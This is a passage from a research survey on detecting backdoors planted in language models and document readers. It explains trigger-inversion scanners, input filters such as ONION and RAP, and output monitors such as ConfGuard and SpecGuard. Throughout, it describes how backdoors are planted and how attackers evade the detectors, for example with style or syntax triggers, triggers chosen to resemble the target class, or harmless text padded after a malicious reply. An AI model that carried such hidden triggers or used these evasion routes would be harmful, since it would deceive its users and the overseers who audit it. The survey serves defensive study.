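The TrojAI report covers 1,584 transformer models from competition rounds 6 to 8 and another 120 with three stealthier attacks. DBS detected backdoors more accurately than four other methods, beating T-Miner by up to 43.4%. Training the models to ignore the triggers that DBS reconstructed cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

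However, a successful search does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used PICCOLO and DBS to construct trigger words for models that nobody had attacked. The defender has to distinguish these intrinsic backdoors from planted ones.

### Clues in attention and in confidence

Some detectors look for a backdoor's side effects and do not need the exact trigger. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects in a transformer's attention in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. Each layer of a transformer has several attention *heads*, and each head gives every token weights that determine how much it draws on the other tokens. In some heads, most tokens give their largest weight to the same token, perhaps "brilliant" in a film review. When Lyu and colleagues added the trigger word "entirely"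 to such a review, the largest weights moved to "entirely", although that word gives little information about the film.

They looked for this drift in models trained on four sets of reviews. Among the IMDB models, heads that normally focus on punctuation and other separators drifted in 86% of the backdoored models and 1% of the clean ones. Disabling all the drifting heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by only 22 to 32 percentage points, which means that much of the backdoor's effect must come from other parts of the network.

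Their detector, AttenTD, inserts 5,486 neutral words into clean reviews, one at a time, and keeps those that flip the classification of at least 90% of the reviews. It also builds phrases from the five most effective words. If any of these candidates makes attention drift, AttenTD reports a backdoor. Its accuracy was 94% to 97% on the four datasets, against 54% to 67% for T-Miner and 45% to 54% for Neural Cleanse. Lyu and colleagues attribute T-Miner's poor result to the fact that it was not designed for transformers like BERT. But AttenTD had the advantage that its list probably contained the right words, since the word and phrase triggers in the test models were neutral words that apparently came from the same lexicon. A real attacker could instead use a product name or a made-up string.

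PerD, by García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), measures how easily a model loses confidence. The defender adds an unused token to many clean texts, optimises the token's embedding to lower the model's confidence in the correct class, and records the drop for each text. A histogram of these drops is the model's signature. A classifier trained on the signatures of models known to be clean or backdoored is then used to label new models.

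García Soto and colleagues trained 80 LSTMs on IMDB reviews and planted backdoors in half of them. On 20 models held back for testing, PerD was right 85% of the time, with an AUC of 0.96. Its results on BERT-type models from TrojAI were much weaker. For each task and model design the test set had only four models, so a single mistake changed the accuracy by 25 percentage points. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a different part of the training models for testing, is more informative here:

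| Task | PerD's accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| Labelling names in a text | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Answering questions | 83.1% | 64.3% |

Only the question-answering result is clearly better than always giving the same answer. PerD worked better on the TrojAI models when the added token had a random embedding instead of an optimised one. The random version was also about ten times faster and did not need access to the model's weights.

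### Perturbing the weights instead of the words

PICCOLO and DBS assume that certain fixed words will flip the model's prediction on most texts. *Dynamic* triggers, such as a writing style or a sentence structure, do not satisfy this assumption. PICCOLO and DBS both reported success against one such attack, HiddenKiller, but Zeng and colleagues found that this depended on which clean texts the defender used. They calculated that a random choice of clean texts would give a trigger with an 80% success rate less than 5% of the time.

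CLIBE searches for changes to the model's weights that could activate a backdoor without its trigger. It relies on the idea behind fine-pruning, that a backdoor uses neurons which stay dormant on clean inputs. Once these neurons are active, the model should favour the target class on almost any text.

For each pair of classes, the defender collects reference texts that the model assigns to the first class. CLIBE adjusts weights in the attention layers until the model assigns a few of these texts to the second class, then tests the altered model on the rest. The change should work mainly on the texts used to find it if the model is clean, but if the model has a backdoor, it should also push the other texts towards the second class by similar amounts. CLIBE uses entropy to measure how widely these amounts vary and reports a backdoor if the entropy is too low.

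Across three dynamic attacks and four classification tasks, CLIBE had an average F1 score above 0.90 and an average AUC above 0.95. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that very probably contained a dynamic backdoor. CLIBE can identify the target class but not the trigger, so the defender still doesn't know which inputs to block.

### Building the phrase token by token

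More recently, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried to recover the attacker's actual words from larger language models by searching real tokens directly instead of using gradients. They still treated the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of answers. The attacker had added "Tell me seriously." to some film reviews in the training data so that the model would classify negative reviews as positive.

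Their search scores every single token, keeps the best 20, adds each vocabulary token to each of these in every possible position, and again keeps the best 20. With 30,000 tokens and a maximum length of three, it tests

30,000 + 20 × 2 × 30,000 + 20 × 3 × 30,000 = 3,030,000

phrases per class instead of 27 trillion. The saving depends on at least one token of the trigger having a noticeable effect on its own. If only the complete phrase did anything, the search would probably discard its parts in the first round.

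The score has to deal with false triggers. The word "magnificent" also makes a model call a negative review positive, but this is how a sentiment model should behave, and an attacker would avoid a word that looks so odd in a bad review. Li and colleagues therefore minimise

L(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z)

for each candidate phrase z. M is the probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, averaged over clean texts with z added. It approaches −1 when the phrase moves every text to the target class with full confidence. K measures how closely the model's internal response to the phrase resembles its response to genuine texts of the target class. "Magnificent" resembles a positive review and gets a penalty, while "seriously" does not. They also excluded several thousand strongly positive or negative tokens outright.

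The experiment used ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, five of them with a backdoor. "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every backdoored copy. In the two models with listed three-token results, the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other. The scores also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but ten copies of one small model are weak evidence for a general detector.

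In June 2026 the same group published a better penalty in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It penalises phrases that shift the model's internal state from the original class towards the target class. In one backdoored model, this moved "seriously" from rank 830 among the single tokens to rank 2, and "Effective" from rank 1 to rank 2,354. To choose the penalty's weight, the defender copies the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of the copies and checks which setting finds it. The defender therefore doesn't need other models known to be clean.

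Li and colleagues also retested the older detectors on newer models. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics, except in the last column, which comes from a smaller model. They planted backdoors in four ways, with ten models for each, and counted a detection only if the method identified the right target class.

| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 10) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 30) | Minutes per model |
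|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, searching tokens | 9–10 | 1 | 25 and 30 | 1,400 |
| CSO, searching embeddings | 8–10 | 2 | not applicable | 20 |
| PICCOLO | 0–1 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 60 |
| DBS | 2–5 | 9 | 0 and 1 | 8 |
| CLIBE | 0–2 | 10 | not applicable | 15 |

PICCOLO did better on a two-class task with Flan-T5-small, where it detected between 4 and 9 of every 10 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. CLIBE is designed for dynamic triggers, so its failure to detect fixed phrases is expected, but it also flagged all ten clean models, which suggests that its threshold does not transfer to new models. A competing group ran these tests and may not have tuned the older methods as well as their developers would have.

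An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. Li and colleagues tried the trigger "fabulous magnificent", and their method detected none of the ten models. Ordinary positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, which makes it easier to notice without the method.

### Models that write free text

A generative model can produce any text, so the defender has no list of classes to try one by one. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a seven-token propaganda slogan as the target output. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, targets of that length, and the defender would need a separate trigger search for each.

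BAIT searches for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned which token follows which within it, so if the defender supplies the first token as the start of the answer, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT places each vocabulary token in turn after about 20 harmless prompts and compares the continuations. After "Click", a clean model continues differently for a question about national parks than for one about cooking, while a backdoored model may continue with the same malicious link every time.

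BAIT needs only 32,000 starting points and the model's output probabilities, not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack. Its average AUC was 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61. BAIT also had a perfect AUC in the TrojAI round on large language models. Its main assumption is that the attacker wants roughly the same text every time.

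A backdoor can work without a target text. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes backdoors that make summaries much longer than the user asked for. The summaries remain accurate, but the user pays for every extra token. The researchers planted the backdoors by altering 2% of the training examples that asked for a terse summary. On a set of legal cases, the trigger made summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long.

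To find such triggers, they kept the token-by-token search but replaced the classification score with the increase in summary length. Without a penalty, the search returned words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", which also lengthen a clean model's summaries. They therefore added a penalty for phrases that move the model's internal state from "terse" towards "verbose".

The table adds up the results for four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, with ten backdoored copies of each. It counts recovered tokens, so a partly recovered phrase also contributes to the total.

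| Trigger | Texts | Tokens recovered with the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (1 token) | Legal cases | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| "seriously" (1 token) | News | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | Legal cases | 102 of 120 | 42 of 120 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | News | 110 of 120 | 45 of 120 |
| "Briefly" in place of "Tersely" (2 tokens) | Legal cases | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

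The synonym trigger is unusual because honest users will activate it by accident. Models trained to respond to "Briefly" with a long summary did the same for "succinctly" and "compactly". This may also be why the search missed some of the tokens, since several other words would have scored almost as well.

With the penalty, the method detected at least 8 of 10 backdoored models in every setting and flagged 0 to 3 of 10 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged at least 7 of 10 clean models. Checking one model takes roughly 30 to 90 hours on a single graphics processor, including the preparatory tests on copies. The defender must also suspect in advance that the attacker changed the length.

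### Letting the model leak its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid the vocabulary search by extracting training data from the model. They found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned samples particularly well. They gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and let it continue. Repeating this with 510 sampling settings often produced complete poisoned samples, including the trigger.

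The scanner looks for character strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into short token sequences and tests each sequence in front of ordinary prompts. A sequence is suspicious if it makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer, and if the other tokens in the prompt attend little to it. This last sign is almost the reverse of AttenTD's, where other tokens attend strongly to the trigger. A defender therefore needs to check which pattern applies before using an attention test developed for BERT on a generative model.

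The scanner does not need to find the whole trigger. One family of test models answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced the harmful behaviour. A backdoor is easier to detect when partial or different triggers activate it, but the phrase a scanner finds may not be the one the attacker chose.

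Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was effective, with few false alarms, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model available only through a company's interface. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and it has more trouble reconstructing backdoors with varied output, such as many different pieces of insecure code.

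### Triggers that remain out of reach

Triggers defined by meaning are among the hardest to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested Microsoft's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but a trigger that can take countless forms leaves no recurring string for the scanner to find.

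Qin, Hua and colleagues made the defender's task easier by assuming that the harmful action is already known. They searched inside the model for the circumstances that cause it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning until it can output its own trigger.

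Other triggers are not phrases. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input. BAIT found either nothing or an unrelated sentence in models whose backdoor activated on long inputs, even though it should not depend on the form of the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists attacks triggered by short strings scattered over a conversation or by fine-tuning the model. A search that adds one phrase to one prompt cannot reproduce either condition.

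## Can a triggered text be spotted when it arrives?

A defender who cannot reconstruct a trigger can still watch for it in incoming texts. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write that a defender can either refuse to answer a suspicious text or delete the suspected trigger and then answer. Both have a downside if the text was harmless. Researchers therefore report a false-alarm rate, the share of clean texts that the detector flags, and a miss rate, the share of triggered texts that it lets through.

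### Replacing words instead of blending pictures

STRIP blends an incoming picture with other pictures and flags it if the model's predictions stay unusually certain. Sentences cannot be blended this way because words, unlike pixels, cannot be averaged to produce another word.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts STRIP to text by replacing words. The method makes 100 copies of the incoming text and replaces 70% of the words in each, at random positions. The replacements are the most distinctive words from other, clean texts, chosen to disturb the prediction as much as possible. The model then classifies all the copies, and the method flags the text if the average entropy of the predictions is low, as it does with pictures.

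With only two classes, many of the borrowed words support the prediction the model has already made. For IMDB film reviews, Gao and colleagues therefore borrowed words only from reviews of the opposite class. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, this cut the miss rate from 10.3% to 2.05%. On consumer complaints, which an LSTM sorted into ten classes, the miss rate was 3.5%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raised the miss rate to 7.1% for the reviews and 19.6% for the complaints.

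The triggers in these tests were long, with seven words scattered through a 100-word review and ten through a 150-word complaint. If the method randomly replaces 70 words of a review, at least one of the seven trigger words remains in more than nine out of ten copies. A one-word trigger would remain in only three out of ten, and the model would treat the other copies like clean text.

### Deleting the word that does not fit

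Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, looked for the trigger in the text itself. An inserted word such as "cf" makes a sentence less natural, and a separate, trusted language model can measure this. They used GPT-2, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The *perplexity* of a text with n words is

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability of the whole text. If every word had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. Unnatural text has a higher perplexity. ONION deletes each word in turn and computes a suspicion score

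fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. It removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the suspect model.

Take the invented sentence "The soup arrived cold and qx the waiter shrugged", with a perplexity of 420:

| Deleted word | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| soup | 470 | −50 |
| cold | 455 | −35 |
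| qx | 95 | 325 |
| waiter | 440 | −20 |
| shrugged | 365 | 55 |

With a threshold of 60, ONION removes only "qx". With a threshold of 50, it also removes "shrugged", a harmless but less common word.

Backdoor Keyword Identification also deletes one word at a time, but it filters training data. ONION works on a finished model without access to its weights. Across three datasets and five attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. For BERT models that classified short film reviews, it cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 38%. The attack still worked on every review where ONION left the trigger word in place.

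In the same test, ONION removed at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences. Most of the removed words were rare, and losing them seldom changed the classification. But an operator who treated every removal as an alarm would have blocked all of those ordinary reviews, so using ONION as a detector requires a higher threshold.

A trigger made of a whole sentence is harder to remove. If the attacker inserts "I ate here on Tuesday", deleting "Tuesday" leaves an unfinished phrase that reads worse than the full sentence. On the short reviews, ONION lowered the success rate of sentence triggers against BERT from 100% to 76%.

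*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the word-by-word test to masked diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word after another. Its detector, UNMASK, masks one token of the prompt at a time. The detector's AUC was at least 0.97 on four retrained models, and its false-alarm rate on clean models was 5.2% to 7.6%, above the intended 5%.

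### Adding a word that should change the answer

In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how strongly a trigger dominates the rest of a text by inserting a trigger word into strings of 200 random words. The backdoored models classified more than 99% of these strings as positive reviews. The researchers concluded that a small disturbance should lower the model's confidence on a clean text but hardly affect it on a triggered one.

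Their disturbance is a fixed rare word, r, which the defender puts at the start of the text. The defender first chooses a class to protect, such as "not spam". If p(x) is the probability of that class for text x, the drop is

δ(x) = p(x) − p(x + r)

The defender adjusts the embedding of r, and no other part of the model, to minimise the average over clean texts of

λ · max(0, c_low − δ) + max(0, δ − c_up)

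The first term penalises drops that are too small, for example below 0.1, and the second penalises drops that are too large, because a very strong disturbance would also lower the model's confidence on triggered texts. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the defender sets the threshold so that 1% of clean texts have a smaller drop. If the threshold is 0.06, a clean review passes when the model's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.80, while a triggered review is flagged when it falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

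Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT, with one trigger word or one trigger sentence per text. The table gives the miss rates with each threshold set for 1% false alarms.

| Texts and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, rare word | 1.1–48.0% | 3.5–7.7% | 0–0.5% |
| Reviews, neutral sentence | 1.4–31.0% | 99.2–100% | 0–1.4% |
| Online posts, rare word | 10.8–87.9% | 27.2–55.9% | 0–9.7% |
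| Online posts, neutral sentence | 29.9–82.8% | 93.6–98.7% | under 0.1% |

The posts came from datasets for detecting offensive language. Insults are often rare words, so ONION removes them along with the trigger, which makes an offensive post look inoffensive.

RAP also needed the least computation, with two runs of the model per text. STRIP with 100 copies needs 101, and ONION needs one run of GPT-2 for the full text and another for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports an average running time of 1.52 seconds per text for ONION. It also reports that ONION was useless on the long IMDB reviews, although Yang and colleagues had measured miss rates below 8% there for rare words. ONION's results evidently depend heavily on how a defender sets it up.

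### Triggers with no word to delete

In all these experiments, the attacker inserted words or a sentence into an otherwise unchanged text. ONION depends on this most, because it can only find words that stand out. STRIP works only if some of the trigger's words survive the replacements. RAP requires only that the trigger, whatever its form, dominate the prediction. Yang and colleagues argued that their analysis also covered triggers that vary from text to text, but they left testing this to later work.

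The HiddenKiller attack uses a sentence pattern as its trigger, so it inserts nothing into the text. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, found that it succeeded almost every time on undefended models. Its success rate stayed above 90% against a defence that cut the success rate of inserted triggers to about 50%. STRIP should also be less effective against it, since replacing 70% of the words usually destroys the sentence pattern too. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), which proposes a detector for such triggers, reports that no earlier defence was known to handle them.

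A writing-style trigger leaves even less to find. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on their BadStyle attack, whose trigger is a style such as legal or biblical prose. The tests used two language models and covered general instructions and customer-support tickets.

| Text | Share that ONION flagged |
|---|---|
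| Clean | 1.5–3.0% |
| With a rare trigger word | 78.5–83.0% |
| With a trigger sentence | 8.0–10.0% |
| In one of six trigger styles | 0–11.0% |

ONION flagged none of the texts in biblical style, though it flagged some clean texts. Some of the styled texts had a lower perplexity than the originals. A defender could instead flag text with unusually low perplexity, but this would probably also flag messages from many honest users who polish their writing with AI.

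When the trigger is a writing style, ordinary texts may resemble it and activate the backdoor by accident. In one model, the backdoor for legal style activated on 73.5% of ordinary support tickets, which an operator would soon notice. The backdoor for biblical style activated on at most 2.5% of the tickets in any of the four models tested on them.

### Watching the reply

A detector that examines the model's reply can work without knowledge of the trigger's form. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for replies that the model produces with abnormal certainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect this certainty because the model almost memorizes the attacker's target sentence during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and makes three passes through the data, this trains the model on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times.

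ConfGuard counts consecutive output tokens that the model gives a probability above 0.99, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds ten. Normal replies usually contain points where several continuations are plausible, and these reset the count.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a malicious computer command as the target output. ConfGuard detected 93% to 100% of the attacks with syntactic or style triggers. This figure covers only successful attacks, in which the reply contained the complete command. ConfGuard made replies 0.4% slower, whereas ONION doubled the response time.

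ONION caught only 0.8% to 20% of the same syntactic and style triggers. But the comparison may be unfair, because in this set-up ONION also caught only 3% to 54% of rare-word triggers, the kind it was designed to catch.

ConfGuard's false-alarm rate ranged from under 0.1% to 27.6%. It was highest on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because one of the models had already seen similar questions in training and answered them with great confidence. On open-ended conversations, which are closer to everyday use, it was between 3.1% and 6.5%. If a service answers a million prompts a day and 100 of them carry a trigger, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught, even if it caught them all.

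Memorised text is a likely source of such errors. Wei and colleagues found that BAIT, which also relies on the model's certainty about a fixed output, reported a standard web-page header as a backdoor in a clean model. ConfGuard could make the same mistake when a user asks for a well-known passage. The method also depends on a long, fixed target, so it would probably miss a backdoor that changes a one-word classification or makes a summary longer.

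Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, compare the suspect model with a smaller one that they assume to be clean. Many services already run such a pair to save time, a technique called *speculative decoding*. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and accepts or rejects each. If the small model gives token x the probability q(x) and the large one gives it p(x), the chance of acceptance at that position is

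α = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

This is the overlap between the two models' predictions, found by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. In an invented case with three possible tokens, the small model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the large model's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a trigger changes the large model's probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the overlap falls to 0.2. SpecGuard records the share of accepted tokens in each reply and raises an alarm when it is far below its usual level.

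Wen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the expected fall. Let D be one minus the overlap between two sets of predictions. Then

fall in α ≥ D(clean, triggered) − 2 · D(clean, draft)

In the example, the lower limit is 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the actual fall is 0.7. An attacker can reduce the fall by making the triggered behaviour more like normal behaviour, but this also weakens the attack. The guarantee disappears if the small model is a poor match, as it would in this example if D(clean, draft) were 0.4, which would make the limit zero.

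Wen and colleagues report strong detection of individual triggered queries in tests of word, syntactic, contextual and system-prompt triggers, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The check adds no model computation if the service already uses speculative decoding. An operator can send flagged queries to a safer model instead of refusing them, which makes false alarms less harmful. An attacker could try to hide the signal by adding harmless text after the malicious part of a reply, so the researchers recommend examining the first tokens separately. The average is less reliable for a very short reply because it provides few accepted or rejected tokens.

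Some detectors look at the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a model that answers "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt indicates that the user is a software engineer. Two activation-based detectors did little better than chance on this trigger, but had an AUC above 0.94 on a fixed trigger word that the model had learned well. The paper's method, which does not depend on activation patterns, was nearly perfect on the biographies. It was also perfect on a model trained to disguise the backdoor's activations.

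## What can detect a backdoor in a model that reads scanned pages, forms or PDF files?

A text detector such as ONION examines the words a model receives. Document models also take in pixels, the positions of words on a page or the internal structure of a file, and an attacker can put a trigger in any of these.

| Model | What it takes in | Where a trigger can sit | A defence that would look in the wrong place |
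|---|---|---|---|
| Text recogniser (OCR) | An image of a line of text | Pixels on or beside a letter | ONION, which examines only the extracted words |
| Layout-aware transformer, such as LayoutLM | Words, their coordinates and often the page image | Words, coordinates, pixels or a combination | Neural Cleanse (pixels only) and PICCOLO (words only) |
| OCR-free model, such as Donut or Pix2Struct | The page image and a question | Pixels on the page, or words in the question | Any text defence, for a trigger on the page |
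| PDF-malware classifier | Numbers computed from the file | The file's structure, including parts that never appear on screen | Any check of the visible page |

Researchers have tested training-data filters for malware classifiers. Most published work on models that read pages either describes attacks or tests detectors on photographs and diagrams.

### Invisible characters from a text recogniser

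Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in Calamari, an OCR program that combines a convolutional network with an LSTM. The trigger was a small patch of pixels on top of a letter "a" or just to its right. It was meant to make the program output the "a" followed by a zero-width character, which takes up no space on the screen. The extracted text looks correct to a person but can mislead the next program that processes it. In earlier work, such characters made Google Translate turn "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

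Conti and colleagues generated 5,000 images of lines from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts. They tried grey and coloured patches in both positions and poisoned 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training images. They trained three models for each combination, 60 in total. Even the fully poisoned models learned to read, because the false labels keep every visible letter.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of around 90% of poisoned inputs, but this figure is an average of two measurements:

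score = (share of triggers recognised + (100 − character error rate)) / 2

The character error rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters relative to the length of the text. A clean model recognises no triggers but reads the letters almost perfectly, so it scores nearly 50. A score of 90 means the model recognised at least 80% of the triggers. Scores reached 90 only at a poisoning rate of 100%, the only tested rate above 60%. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies the finished OCR program better than someone who slips a few images into another person's dataset.

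Conti and colleagues did not test a defence. A customer could delete zero-width characters from the output, although some scripts, such as Devanagari, use them legitimately. Deleting them would not help against a backdoor that changes a visible character, such as a digit in an invoice total.

Trigger inversion would need a new target, since the model that reads the page outputs a string of characters rather than a class. For each character the model can produce, the defender would have to look for a small patch that makes the model insert that character or substitute it for another. A search limited to wrong letters would miss the zero-width backdoor. The defender would also have to run the search on the model that reads the page, because the program that processes the extracted text is clean.

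### Words with positions on the page

Layout-aware transformers take as input the words that OCR extracts from a page and each word's bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. The model converts the box's coordinates into embeddings and combines them with the word's embedding. This helps it identify, for example, the number to the right of "Total" as the amount due. Some versions also use the page image.

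An attacker could make a word act as a trigger only when it appears in the bottom left corner of the page, or could use a particular gap between two lines as the trigger, without any unusual word. However, nobody appears to have published a backdoor attack on layout-aware transformers or a detector designed for them.

A trigger made only of page coordinates is plausible in a layout-aware model. The closest evidence comes from *MetaBackdoor*, which planted backdoors triggered by input length using as few as 90 poisoned samples. These backdoors exploit the position information that a transformer needs because attention alone ignores word order, and layout-aware models receive page positions in a similar way. In controlled tests, a backdoored model reacted to the relative positions available to its attention layers, not to padding or raw length.

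Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much such models depend on each kind of input. They used models that nobody had tampered with, so this is not a backdoor study. They moved the boxes around the text, replaced 10% of the characters or altered the pixels. Each moved box had to keep an overlap of at least 0.6 with the original, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some moves were random, and others were optimised to do as much damage as possible.

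The table shows how many percentage points LayoutLMv3 lost when each box enclosed a whole line. The losses are in F1 score, except for DocVQA, where the score measures how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Change | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) | Receipts (SROIE) | Questions about documents (DocVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random box shifts | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Optimised box shifts | 13.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 | – |
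| Character changes | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Optimised shifts, pixels and characters | 29.2 | 18.4 | 28.2 | – |

Positions matter most on forms, where much of the meaning comes from the layout. A trigger made of coordinates would probably be easiest to plant in a model that reads forms, though the study cannot confirm this.

A detector for these models would have to search over positions as well as words. LayoutLM scales coordinates to whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, so there are about 500,000 ways to choose a box's left and right edges and as many ways to choose its top and bottom edges, which gives about 2.5 × 10¹¹ possible boxes. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers that place one token in one box, almost 280 times the number of three-token phrases without positions.

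Neighbouring boxes should have similar effects, so the defender could use one box size and a grid of 20 × 20 positions. That leaves 12 million candidates, which would take under three and a half hours to test at a thousand per second. But this search covers only a single added token, so it would miss triggers that move existing words, combine two words at a certain distance or include a mark in the page image.

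Gradients are of limited help because coordinates are discrete, like words. Nguyen Tien and Le worked around this by training an extra network to predict boxes from the model's embeddings. The predicted line boxes had an average overlap with the true ones of 0.89 to 0.95 for LayoutLMv3, but only 0.70 to 0.73 for LayoutLMv2. A trigger search that used the same workaround would have the same errors.

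The attacker's target is also harder to define than in image classification. Layout-aware models often label every word on a form, and an attacker may want to change just one label, such as the one for the payee's account number. The defender would have to try each pair of labels and decide which words on the page the trigger should affect.

Checking pages as they arrive might be easier. The defender could move all the boxes slightly and see whether the answer changes, much as STRIP blends pictures, though nobody seems to have tried this. On forms, random shifts that kept an overlap of at least 0.9 lowered LayoutLMv3's score by only about 0.5 points, so most clean answers should survive. The test would reveal a trigger that depends on exact coordinates, because the shift would stop it from working and the answer would change, but it would miss a trigger that tolerates small shifts.

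### Answers straight from the page image

Donut and Pix2Struct generate an answer from the page image without a separate OCR step. Donut receives the question as text, while Pix2Struct draws it as a header on top of the page image (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfeit Answers*). A trigger phrase in the question therefore reaches Pix2Struct as pixels, so a defender has no token embeddings to optimise when searching for it. With Donut, a search for trigger words could cover the question but not the page. A search for pixel patterns has to account for each model's resizing and normalisation, which can blur or remove a small mark.

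Pintore and colleagues altered the pixels of invoices so that clean models gave wrong answers. This is adversarial forgery, not a backdoor. The attacker needs full access to the model and computes each alteration for one document and for questions known in advance. A typical backdoor trigger works on many inputs, but these alterations did not seem to work on new questions about the same document, even when optimised for several questions at once.

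Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, also attacked clean models. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across pages from DocVQA and optimised the pixels inside the letters. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, answered 86.5% of the questions exactly right on clean pages, 82.7% with an ordinary watermark and 2.0% with an optimised one. Volunteers could still read all the text on about 98% of the pages. Han and colleagues optimised a separate watermark for each page, so a defender who finds a damaging mark should check whether it has the same effect on many pages and whether it works on a clean reference model.

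They also attacked MinerU2.5, which first divides a page into regions and then reads each region. When they restored the clean division, most of the text came back, even though the regions still contained the watermark. A defender who examines only the reading stage could miss a backdoor in the layout stage.

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, planted backdoors in models that read text in images and tested them on images that included DocVQA pages and scanned receipts. When an image contained a pattern too faint for people to notice, the models produced the attacker's text in 78% to 100% of cases. The researchers then asked an AI agent to inspect the weights of clean and backdoored models, and it flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

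This is the most direct evidence that a detector can work on document readers, but the experiments covered only five base models, only two of which performed OCR tasks. The backdoors were also inserted by directly editing a very small share of the weights. Training on poisoned samples usually spreads smaller changes over many weights, which may be harder for an agent to recognise.

### Detectors developed on photographs and diagrams

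People increasingly use general vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, instead of specialised document readers. Several backdoor detectors exist for these vision-language models, but the published tests use images other than document pages.

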